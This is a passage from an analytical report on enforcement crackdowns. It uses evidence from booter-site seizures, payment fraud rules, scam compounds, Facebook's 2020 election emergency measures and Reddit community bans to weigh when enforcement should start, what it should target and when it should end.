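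Delaying bans to protect a detector also assumes that a company may reasonably accept the harm done in the meantime. A spoiled match is an annoyance, but a company that watches a fraudster empty bank accounts for 30 days is choosing to let people be robbed. A sensible compromise is to act at once on serious harm and batch the rest, although the immediate bans will reveal something about the detector.

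The evidence for batch bans is thin and consists mostly of companies' own explanations. The number of accounts banned in one day can't show how much cheating immediate bans would have prevented. A proper trial would be hard to run because if a company banned half the users of a cheat immediately and delayed the rest, the seller would learn from the first bans that the cheat had been detected and warn everyone. The company would have to randomise whole cheating programs instead of users, and it may not face enough of them for a clear result.

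### Making the choice and spotting a mistake

Accidents and victims' reports are a safer guide to whether a crackdown was well timed than the number of offenders caught, which can rise or fall for several reasons. During one German speed-enforcement marathon, a police officer in Ulm told a newspaper that catching few speeders was a good result. He was probably right, because accidents fell too. Rajasthan's fixed checkpoints also caught fewer and fewer drunk drivers, but there the drivers appear to have changed roads. ETSC's *Enforcement marathon yields increase in German speeders* (2014) reports 93,000 violations during that year's nationwide marathon, 10,000 more than the year before, from about the same number of cars. Drivers may have been taking the announcements less seriously, or the police may have chosen better places.

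Announcing a crackdown lets honest people prepare, a benefit these studies don't measure. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Potential Criticisms and Negative Consequences of Crackdowns*, several studies found that police could win public support by explaining a crackdown beforehand. A company that closes a popular feature without warning will annoy many more honest users than offenders. A company can announce that stricter enforcement is coming without revealing which signals it will look for.

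| Choice | When it fits | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the dates | The budget is too small to deter everywhere, and offenders lose a lot by waiting or acting early | Harm rises just before the start or just after the end, and the control shows no such rise |
| Randomise times or places | Offenders can easily wait or switch, and even a modest risk puts them off | Catches continue, but harm doesn't fall anywhere because the risk is too thinly spread |
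| Run a short crackdown | Offenders already know what a crackdown involves, or the danger itself lasts only a few days | Harm is still falling on the last day because offenders are only beginning to notice |
| Run a long crackdown | Offenders have seen little enforcement and expect it to stop soon | Harm is back near its expected level before the crackdown ends |
| Delay bans and batch them | Each offence does little damage, and offenders adapt by testing the detector | The next version of the cheat appears as quickly as it did after immediate bans |

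## Choosing what to shut: evidence from fraud and online crime

An online criminal business needs several things at once, such as a website, a way to take payment, adverts and the machines that do the work. A planner who can close only one should close the one that is hardest to replace. The best evidence comes from booters, websites that knock other sites or home internet connections offline for a fee. Police have seized them in batches since 2018, often just before Christmas, and researchers have counted the attacks before and after.

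### How a booter works

A booter sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines until it can't respond. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) put the price at a few dollars, or about $20 for a month of unlimited use. Attacks typically last five to ten minutes. The customers include gamers who want to disconnect an opponent and teenagers who want to disrupt an online school exam, and many wrongly believe the service is legal.

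Booters often attack through other people's servers. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured server, known as a reflector, and forges the return address so that the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought attacks on their own equipment and found that the booters had used 868 reflectors of one type, out of perhaps 9 million available.

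Attack capacity is scarcer. Some booters pass their customers' orders to a larger one, and ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of the automated orders that Vu and colleagues saw arriving at seized sites. Closing one supplier can therefore stop several booters. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues say they think this happened in April 2018, when police closed a large booter called Webstresser and a cluster of smaller ones disappeared too.

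### The 2018 seizures

On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, which took seven working booters offline. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide were then 32 percent below the expected level for ten weeks. Kopp and colleagues studied the same seizures and found that requests to reflectors fell steeply, but that there was no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack.

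Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies handled seasonal change. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizures with the same number of days afterward, while Collier and colleagues adjusted for a rising trend and the usual seasonal pattern. If attacks would otherwise have risen, the before-and-after comparison understates the effect of the seizures. The two groups also counted different attacks. Kopp and colleagues' tally of attacked systems covered only large attacks through time servers, while Collier and colleagues saw most of the fall in attacks through another kind of server.

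Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the trend and then matched them to police actions, which makes it easier to mistake a chance dip for an effect of policing. The differences between countries ease this concern, though. Attacks on American targets fell by 49 percent while attacks on French targets hardly changed, perhaps because France has a large market of French-language booters.

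Some customers moved to a competitor. The seizures closed two of the three leading booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the market as it recovered. Kopp and colleagues found one seized booter running again within three days at a web address registered six months earlier, and the login they had used before the seizure still worked there.

A takedown can also provoke new attacks. After Dutch police led the closure of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, and Collier and colleagues believe these were reprisals. The net-effect formula has no term for harm that a crackdown causes rather than displaces, so a planner would have to subtract it separately.

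### Sites that returned without their customers

On 14 December 2022 police in several countries seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five of the 48 returned, after a median of 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

Most customers did not return when the sites seized in December were replaced. The original sites had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and the replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the drop at 80 to 90 percent, although the drop calculated from these rounded counts is closer to 75 to 80 percent.

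An operator can buy a new address in minutes, but customers have to find it. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, and operators announced them in chat channels, which not every customer follows. A major directory of booters had shut itself down after the December seizures, and booters have since almost disappeared from search results. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one, so at least that many knew of an alternative, but the rest may not have.

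Attacks fell less than visits did. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed open throughout. Vu and colleagues estimate, from four separate counts, that attacks fell 20 to 40 percent overall after December 2022. The last column below shows their regression estimates, which adjust for trend and season, converted to percentages.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks, before and after | Raw fall | Adjusted fall |
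|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy reflectors | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, a security company (attack types common among booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own public counters | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and then the Hopscotch count rose above its earlier level. Some of that excess could be postponed attacks, but the data are not enough to separate them from ordinary growth.

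Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the Hopscotch count was 37 percent below the level the model predicted and the Netscout count was 18 percent below. These falls were about the same as those during the seizures a year later. The other two counts showed no significant fall in 2021, so the seizures probably did have some effect. But the data include only two Decembers, too few to separate the effect of a takedown from that of the holidays, so Vu and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound.

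It is also unclear whether attacks usually rise or fall at Christmas. The FBI chose its date in 2018 to disrupt an expected holiday increase, while Vu and colleagues note that attacks commonly decline around then. A planner should check earlier years' counts before choosing a date. If attacks do rise over the holidays, a six-week reduction is long enough to cover the holiday period, and the later recovery matters less. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, defends short disruptions on these grounds.

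### Why the second round did less

The May 2023 seizures had no statistically significant effect on attacks in any of the four estimates. The AmpPot estimate was a 33 percent fall, the Hopscotch estimate was a 27 percent rise, and the other two were close to zero.

The police closed far fewer sites in May, and the operators were better prepared. Once they had registered a new address, they typically had a working site within 2 hours, compared with 8 hours in December. They had also begun to move their registrations away from American companies, which had registered 88 percent of the addresses seized in December but only 69 percent of those seized in May.

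The operators who were easiest to discourage had also gone. Twenty-three booters never returned after December, and some of their owners offered their code for sale or looked for freelance work. A repeated crackdown may therefore stop fewer acts and displace a larger share, because only the committed operators are left. However, the comparison slightly favours the December crackdown over the May one, because a Christmas dip may have added to its effect.

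Police have continued the shutdowns anyway. In April 2026, an operation across 21 countries closed 53 web addresses, made four arrests and sent warnings to more than 75,000 suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). On 15 September, the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which reportedly had over 550,000 users. The department had already seized another of the site's addresses in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

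Early figures from Link11, a company that sells protection against these attacks, show that attacks on European organisations fell by 42 percent in the first half of 2026 but reached record intensity. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, credits the police with some of the fall and attributes the intensity to hijacked cloud servers and huge botnets, which are networks of infected machines. If the average attack now does 1.7 times as much damage, total damage has barely changed. Collier and colleagues saw signs of a similar shift from reflectors to botnets after the 2018 seizures. But the people behind the largest attacks may never have been booter customers, and Link11's count has no control, so it can't show how much the police achieved.

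### Payments, adverts and warnings

Seizures act on the seller, while other measures make buying harder or less attractive. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The other 89 percent could have gone to a booter that still took PayPal, so this figure isn't an estimate of v, the share of misuse that changes venue. But it does suggest that a payment method can be harder for casual buyers to replace than a website.

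Payment controls are also difficult to repeat, because booters moved to cryptocurrency and no single company can block those payments the way PayPal closed their accounts. The booter vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

Closing the place where booters advertised had the longest-lasting effect of any measure that Collier and colleagues examined. In October 2016, after a phone call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums removed the forum's booter section and banned the adverts. Attacks then ran 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks. A replacement forum attracted only about 800 members. However, police had arrested vDOS's two alleged operators the month before, and other arrests followed, so the ban may not explain the whole drop.

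From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing at about three-fifths of the American rate. During the campaign they stopped growing, while American growth accelerated. Vu and colleagues put the campaign's cost at a few thousand pounds.

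Attacks on Britain jumped in August, two months after the adverts ended. The effect seems to have worn off soon after the campaign, although Collier and colleagues call the reduction lasting. The jump may include postponed attacks. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. American and Dutch agencies still bought similar adverts to accompany the April 2026 seizures, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*.

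A warning like this mainly reaches people who are still looking for a booter. An established customer with a bookmarked site never sees it, so adverts probably deter newcomers more than existing users. In 2022 the National Crime Agency also ran fake booters to reach people who were ready to buy. The sites let visitors register and then warned them. They received about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly in a brief burst, and forum users began telling one another to avoid such sites.

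### Payment fraud: a new method or a larger total?

Criminals changed their methods when chip cards were introduced. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, so counterfeit cards stopped working in shops that required chips. Fraudsters could still use stolen card numbers online, or copied cards in countries where machines read the stripe.

European rules later closed part of the online gap by requiring strong customer authentication, which means two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on a phone. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, finds the checks still effective against the kinds of fraud they were designed for. But criminals increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves, and these customers pass every check because they are who they claim to be. Payment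 Expert (2025) reports that such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024.

Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where strong authentication is often not required, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). One would expect displaced fraud to go there, but the ratio may have been just as high before the rules, so it doesn't prove that fraud moved.

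Total fraud in the area rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024, according to The Paypers. A&O Shearman reports that card fraud grew by only 4 percent in 2024, to €1.3 billion, while credit transfer fraud grew by 24 percent, to €2.5 billion. Transfers therefore account for roughly four-fifths of that year's increase.

The European Banking Authority describes the fraud rate as stable, at around 0.002 percent of the value of all payments. If so, losses rose mainly because people moved more money. But the rate could have risen by 60 percent, from 0.0015 to 0.0024 percent, and both figures would still round to 0.002.

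In Britain, losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). Losses from authorised transfers, which victims make themselves, rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million, and total losses rose by 4 percent. These percentages imply that unauthorised losses fell by roughly £37 million while authorised losses rose by roughly £92 million.

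| Type of fraud | 2024 (approximate) | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £740 million | £703 million | −£37 million |
| Authorised transfers | £484 million | £576 million | +£92 million |
| Total | £1,225 million | £1,280 million | +£55 million |

Even if the entire fall in unauthorised fraud had shifted to authorised transfers, it would explain only 40 percent of the increase there, leaving £55 million of growth. Displacement probably explains even less, because investment scams alone rose by about £63 million. Persuading someone to invest over several weeks takes different skills from using a stolen card number, so by Cornish and Clarke's reasoning the two are poor substitutes. Online card fraud also rose by 3 percent to £423.5 million, according to Computer Weekly.

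Britain also requires banks to repay most victims of authorised transfer fraud, which gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rules cover transfers between British accounts, up to £85,000 (City AM, *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*). The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp increases in transfers within a single bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the rules cover. Venue displacement would produce this pattern, but scammers may simply have found more victims who use those routes.

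Repaying victims doesn't by itself reduce fraud, because the criminal keeps the money and the bank bears the loss. Case counts can also mislead. Reported cases rose by 11 percent in 2025, but UK Finance (2026), the trade body that collects the figures, counts each card or account separately, so one person can appear several times.

These measures are permanent, and the figures are yearly totals. They can suggest how much fraud shifts to other methods, but a bank that tightens its checks only for Christmas also needs to know how much is postponed until January, which requires daily or weekly counts. The amount postponed is likely to depend on the type of fraud. A thief can still use a stolen card number in January if the owner hasn't cancelled it, whereas somebody making false tax refund claims has more reason to act during the filing season and may try another method instead of waiting.

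### Moving across borders

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, where workers run online fraud, often after traffickers have tricked them into coming. In February 2025, a militia in eastern Myanmar released about 7,000 people from compounds near the Thai border. The UN human rights office had estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people were being held in compounds in Myanmar, so the number released was equal to about 6 percent of that estimate.

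The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in April 2025 that police pressure had pushed scam operators into more remote parts of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, and that the industry was spreading to Africa and South America. The industry might have expanded to other continents even without that pressure. In January 2026, thousands of workers left compounds in Cambodia during another crackdown. The number who leave is a poor measure of the fraud prevented, because managers can take their money and contacts elsewhere and recruit again. Victim reports from the countries that scammers target would be a better measure.

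Online adverts can cross a border without the criminal moving. Taiwan requires platforms to verify advertisers' identities. At the end of 2025, Reuters, citing internal Meta documents, reported that scam adverts in Taiwan fell sharply after the checks began. But Meta's system showed the blocked advertisers' adverts more often to people in other countries.

A fraudulent advertiser who budgets $1,000 to reach people in five countries may not notice when one of them starts requiring verification, because an automated system can spend the same $1,000 in the other four. The usual obstacles to displacement don't apply, since the offender makes no new decision. Regulators in Taiwan, for example, would see only the improvement in their own country. A company can prevent this displacement by blocking an unverified advertiser everywhere as soon as one country requires verification. Germany's steering-lock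 rule worked in a similar way, because it covered older cars as well as new ones and so left thieves no unprotected older cars to steal.

### How hard each closure is to replace

| What closes | What the offender needs instead | Evidence on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A seller's website | A new address, and a way to tell customers about it | Sites return in a day or two, most of their visitors don't, and attacks recover in about six to ten weeks |
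| A payment route | Another route that buyers already use | Few of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, but booters as a whole adapted |
| Access without proof of identity | A borrowed or stolen identity, or a country that doesn't check | Adverts blocked in Taiwan appeared elsewhere automatically |
| A buyer's belief that the service is safe and legal | Nothing the seller can easily buy | British attacks stopped growing during the warnings and jumped two months after they ended |

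The short-lived effect of a seizure matters less in a crackdown of a few weeks than in a permanent campaign, as long as customers take longer to return than the crackdown lasts. Payment and identity checks may be harder to get round, but they take time to build and inconvenience honest users, so they fit better into baseline enforcement. Warnings are easy to add to either. Police already add them to booter seizures by redirecting each seized address to a page about the law, which reaches established customers as well as the newcomers who see the search adverts.

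## Ending a crackdown: emergency measures and bans on social media

A social media platform that tightens its moderation for an election has to decide when to relax it. Facebook, the company now called Meta, faced that decision in December 2020, and leaked documents and a congressional investigation later showed how it decided. It had prepared 63 temporary "break the glass" measures for the US presidential election of 3 November. It had withdrawn many of them by 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat.

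### What Facebook changed, and for how long

Most of the measures slowed the spread of posts instead of deleting them. One reduced a post's reach in proportion to the estimated chance that it broke the rules, so a post that software rated 5 percent likely to break them lost 5 percent of its reach. Facebook (2020) wrote in its account of the election that it had used similar measures for the 2018 midterms.

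The fullest list of dates is in a staff draft from the House committee that investigated the attack. The committee never published the draft, but Just Security (2023) did.

| Measure | Started | Withdrawn | After 6 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the reach of posts likely to incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | Restored until 25 January |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | Still in force |
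| Reduce the reach of posts with phrases alleging voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Restored for two specific false claims until 30 January |
| Reduce the reach of users who had repeatedly posted debunked claims | 5 November | 3 December | Restored from 14 to 29 January |
| Favour news from higher-quality publishers | 7 November | 10 December | Restored from 13 January to 16 February |

Facebook added the November measures after violent and inciting posts rose, by some counts, by as much as 45 percent. By early December its figures for incitement were back at their pre-election level. It set 8 December as the target for withdrawing the measures, but ended some earlier and extended others several times. The draft counts at least 34 withdrawals. An earlier Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the number at up to 22.

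Facebook switched off three emergency measures too soon by mistake, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful and violent speech. An employee noticed on 8 December, but the company left the measures off because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

### Did the measures work?

In the best-known estimate, the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24 percent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year around the election. The estimate comes from *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science* by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024). They used Facebook's data on views of links to more than a thousand news sources, which an outside service had rated for accuracy.

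Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* describes this as a cut of at least 24 percent in views of misinformation, but the letter reports a drop in the untrustworthy share of the news people saw. If that share falls from 10 percent to 7.6 percent while people read a third more news, they see about as many untrustworthy articles as before. The average untrustworthy article did lose views, though, and Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of false claims after the vote may have hidden a larger effect.

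The timing makes it hard to say which measure was responsible. The lower share is an average over four months, including nearly eight weeks when Facebook had switched off its preference for higher-quality publishers. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found little effect from that preference, although it looked at traffic to all news sources together and at five prominent outlets.

Bagchi and colleagues wrote their letter to correct how an experiment was interpreted. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a feed in date order and left others with the algorithmic feed. Untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the date-ordered one, so the algorithm appeared to protect people from them. But the emergency changes overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If those changes cut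 the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24 percent on those days and didn't affect the date-ordered feed, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 32 percent under Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the date-ordered feed only with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stand. Meta said it had been open about the measures. The project's independent observer recalled that the company had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) rejected the charge that academics on the project had let Meta control how they coded the data. Their critics object in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.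 Whoever is right, a company that runs a crackdown during an experiment should record the date of every change, because the crackdown alters the control group too.

A later paper from the same project, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), did examine the measures. It covers about a billion posts that Americans reshared between July 2020 and January 2021, with detailed data on the 12 million that had at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of those 12 million "false".

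| Period | Enforcement | Average reshares of a widely shared false post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October | Usual | 770 |
| 9 October to 10 December | High | 495 |
| 11 to 31 December | Usual | 572 |
| January | High | 534 |

The number of widely shared false posts changed much more than their average size. The number fell by about 90 percent between July and the start of December, compared with 70 percent for political posts and 30 percent for all posts. Views of false posts were close to zero just before the election, jumped the day after, then declined again. In December, as Facebook withdrew the measures, the number of widely shared false posts rose roughly tenfold.

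The fall began in July, three months before the emergency measures, so the measures can't explain most of it. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook was already tightening its moderation, but Meta did not give them the details they asked for. They also argue that December isn't normally a busy time for political falsehoods. But in December 2020, Trump's supporters held a large rally in Washington on the 12th and Georgia was about to vote in a runoff election, so people may simply have been posting more false claims. The January figure is also a poor test because the high-enforcement period starts on the 1st, while Facebook restored the first measures on the 6th, according to the staff draft.

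The weeks before the vote provide the stronger evidence, because falsehoods should become more common as an election approaches, and a drop almost to zero is hard to explain without enforcement. González-Bailón and colleagues call their study descriptive. They also say the jump on the day after the vote, while the measures were in force, means that either Facebook had chosen the wrong measures or enforcement couldn't keep up.

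Reducing how many people see false content doesn't necessarily reduce the harm it does. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month experiment around the 2020 election. For half of the nearly 16,000 volunteers, the experiment blocked posts from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. This cut their exposure to those sources by about 70 percent in the affected feeds, but the researchers detected no change in belief in false claims, polarisation or trust in the media.

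*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) notes that the dose was small, at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The emergency measures had also already reduced what the control group saw. An experiment on individual beliefs is a weak test of measures meant to slow the organisation of a violent movement, because a few thousand people can storm a building without any change in average opinion.

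### Did Facebook stop too early?

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked the internal documents, says the company removed its safeguards too soon to protect its growth. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that many of her colleagues had lobbied to keep the measures longer, and to make some of them permanent. On 3 December, Facebook's leaders discussed a senator's request to maintain the protections until Georgia's runoff on 5 January. They thought the measures were meant for national events that might overwhelm normal moderation, not for a state election.

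Meta says it planned for a contested result all along. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen, the executive then in charge of this work, says the company turned off some measures gradually as the signals that had prompted them returned to earlier levels, and left many in place through the inauguration on 20 January. He calls it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one item in a long list of precautions. A company spokesman said the measures it needed stayed "in place well into February".

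The dates in the staff draft fit much of this, because Facebook never withdrew some of the measures. But it withdrew several others in December, restored them after the attack, and still had them in force in late January and February. Sources also disagree about a limit on how many people a user could invite to groups each day. Michigan Public reports that Facebook kept the limit after the election, while the staff draft says Facebook withdrew it on 16 December.

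The "Stop the Steal" movement grew fastest while the measures were on, which is the best argument in Facebook's defence. The first group, created the day after the vote, gained more than 360,000 members in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it. Its organisers and members moved to other groups, some of which they had set up as backups. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. Facebook had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, so moderators had to wait for a group to break other rules. Another month of the same measures might not have changed much.

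Facebook's review of the invitation limit partly supports this. Lower limits cut accepted invitations by 16 to 29 percent and the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent, but had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most. The reviewers added that the limit had slowed hundreds of people who were sending invitations to the first Stop the Steal group.

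So Facebook probably ended the measures too early, because the result was still in dispute and everyone knew when Congress would meet. That doesn't show that keeping them would have prevented the attack. Facebook's motive is also unclear. Haugen blames the pursuit of growth, while the committee's staff put more weight on the company's fear of angering Republican politicians. Either way, people who wanted the measures gone had a say in when they ended, which is a good reason to settle the conditions for ending a crackdown before it begins.

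### A date, a risk level or a taper

A fixed end date is easy to announce and hard to change under pressure. But the danger may continue after that date, and offenders who know the date can wait until it passes. Twitter tied the end of some measures to an event instead. It had been hiding prominent rule-breaking tweets behind a warning that users had to click through. It stopped adding these warnings on 7 November, when news organisations called the election, although claims of fraud were only beginning.

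A crackdown should last until the misuse is no longer useful, which may be well after the event that prompted the crackdown. False claims about the 2020 election result remained useful after election day, until the inauguration. Facebook paused political advertising until then.

Ending a crackdown when a measured risk falls avoids having to guess an end date in advance, but the crackdown itself lowers the measured risk. Suppose a platform normally has 100 posts a day that incite violence. After an election people write 250 a day, and an emergency filter blocks 60 percent of them. The platform then counts the normal 100 a day, although people are still writing 250.

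| | Before the election | After it, filter on | After it, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Posts blocked | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Posts that people see | 100 | 100 | 250 |

If a filter removes 60% of the posts it targets and the normal level is 100 a day, a return to normal means 40 visible posts a day while the filter is on. Staff who see 100 may conclude that things are already back to normal and switch the filter off, and the next day people see 250. Facebook's incitement figures in early December may have had this flaw, since several measures against incitement were still running. A platform can avoid it by counting attempted posts instead of visible ones, as long as the crackdown doesn't also change what people try to post.

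The other weakness of a risk level is that it covers only the risk someone chose to measure. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Facebook's election team, proposed a group to study false claims that the election was illegitimate. He said Rosen refused because even studying the problem would make people expect action. On 7 December the company's security staff judged that the protests were "losing momentum".

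A taper limits the damage from a wrong decision, because the platform can stop halfway if harm rises. Facebook tapered some measures, including its preference for higher-quality publishers, which it reduced to 75 percent on 1 December, 50 percent on the 3rd and 25 percent on the 8th, and ended on the 10th. Steps of two to five days leave little time to detect a change in harm, especially when counts normally vary between weekdays and weekends. Facebook was also loosening other measures over the same days, so even after a clear rise in harm it would not have known which one to restore.

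Lifting the measures more slowly, one at a time, would reveal more about the effect of each, but it would keep restrictions on honest users for longer. If 34 measures each took a week, the last would end eight months after the election. As a compromise, the platform could group similar measures and start with those that burden honest users most and appear least effective. It could also lift a measure first in a random selection of regions, as in the trials with towns, and compare those regions with the rest.

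All three rules need a condition for restarting the measures. Facebook could restore measures quickly, but it waited until the attack on the Capitol. Fortune (2021) reports that managers approved several additional measures at emergency meetings later that day. Brian Fishman, who led the company's work on dangerous organisations, had seen "really concerning" signs immediately after 1 January, and on 5 January he asked for a crisis centre for the next day. If Facebook had decided in December to restore the measures when such signs appeared, it could have done so before the crowd reached the Capitol.

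Platforms also need monitoring staff to detect a rebound after emergency measures end. Facebook announced on 2 December that it was splitting up its election team, and Twitter moved staff to other work after the vote. During election week, more than 80 percent of the views of tweets that Twitter put behind warnings came after the warning was in place, compared with half over the whole period from 27 October to 7 November. Keeping the monitoring staff for several weeks after the measures end costs less than keeping the measures.

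The effect of ending a crackdown also depends on the baseline enforcement a platform returns to. In 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, it also switched off systems that its own analyses had found could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90 percent. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports a count in which violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 after Meta relaxed its rules that January. The count has no control, and a new president took office the same month, so some of the increase probably had other causes. But a platform that returns to weaker rules after its next election crackdown should expect a larger rebound than Facebook had in 2020.

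### When the ban is permanent

People affected by a permanent ban can't wait it out, so they can only move, change their behaviour or give up. In June 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people, and later banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues compared the forums' members with similar Reddit users before and after the bans by counting hateful words from a list based on the two forums' language.

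After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, 41 percent of one forum's members and 33 percent of the other's stopped posting or deleted their accounts, according to BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*. The use of hateful words fell by 91 percent among r/fatpeoplehate users and 81 percent among r/CoonTown users, according to the paper's figures in ITPro's *Reddit's ban on hate groups leads to far less abuse*. Forums that took in the remaining members saw no noticeable increase in abuse. A fixed word list would miss newly invented insults, but *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) also found that r/fatpeoplehate users commented less after the ban and that more of them stopped entirely.

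Reddit succeeded where Facebook failed with Stop the Steal partly because it kept closing replacement forums. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) recounts that many r/fatpeoplehate users created new forums, which Reddit quickly banned too. But these results cover only Reddit. Many of the users who left went to another network that didn't moderate what they said, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have left other sites to deal with them.

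Reddit repeated the approach on a much larger scale in June 2020, when it banned thousands of forums but not the people who used them. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studies that ban with data on nearly every comment on the site. Closing so many forums together removes the nearest substitutes as well as the original, though it leaves other websites open, so it resembles Germany's steering-lock rule more than England's.

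### Fewer people, but more extreme?

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and the other was r/Incels, a forum for men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. Under pressure from Reddit, members of each had set up a new site and urged everyone to follow. The researchers looked for a sudden change in activity at the time of each move and matched users' accounts across the old and new sites.

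Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than they had on Reddit. But users of the new Trump site showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before, while the researchers found no such consistent change among the incels.

A community can become more extreme on average without any member changing. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 members each write five hostile posts a day and the other 900 write none, for an average of 0.5 per member. If 700 of the harmless members don't follow the forum to its new site, the average rises to about 1.7, although the total is still 500 hostile posts a day. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tracked individual users as well as the whole community. For the people a forum targets, the total matters more than the average, unless isolation makes the remaining members more willing to act.

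Something similar happened at Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. In September 2022, after a public campaign, the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting the site, and other companies withdrew their services over the following months. Anh Vu, who also led the 2025 booter study, examined the results with Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson in *No Easy Way Out*. The forum went offline repeatedly for several weeks, and some activity moved to the messaging app Telegram. Then the campaigners lost interest, and users returned to the original address.

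Activity on Kiwi Farms settled at about half its previous level. Roughly 87 percent of casual users left, but only about half of the core members did. The publicity also attracted newcomers, whose posts became more toxic during their first weeks. If half the harassing posts stopped, the remaining ones would have to do at least twice as much harm on average to cancel the gain. That is possible, since core members probably organised much of the worst harassment, but nobody has measured it.

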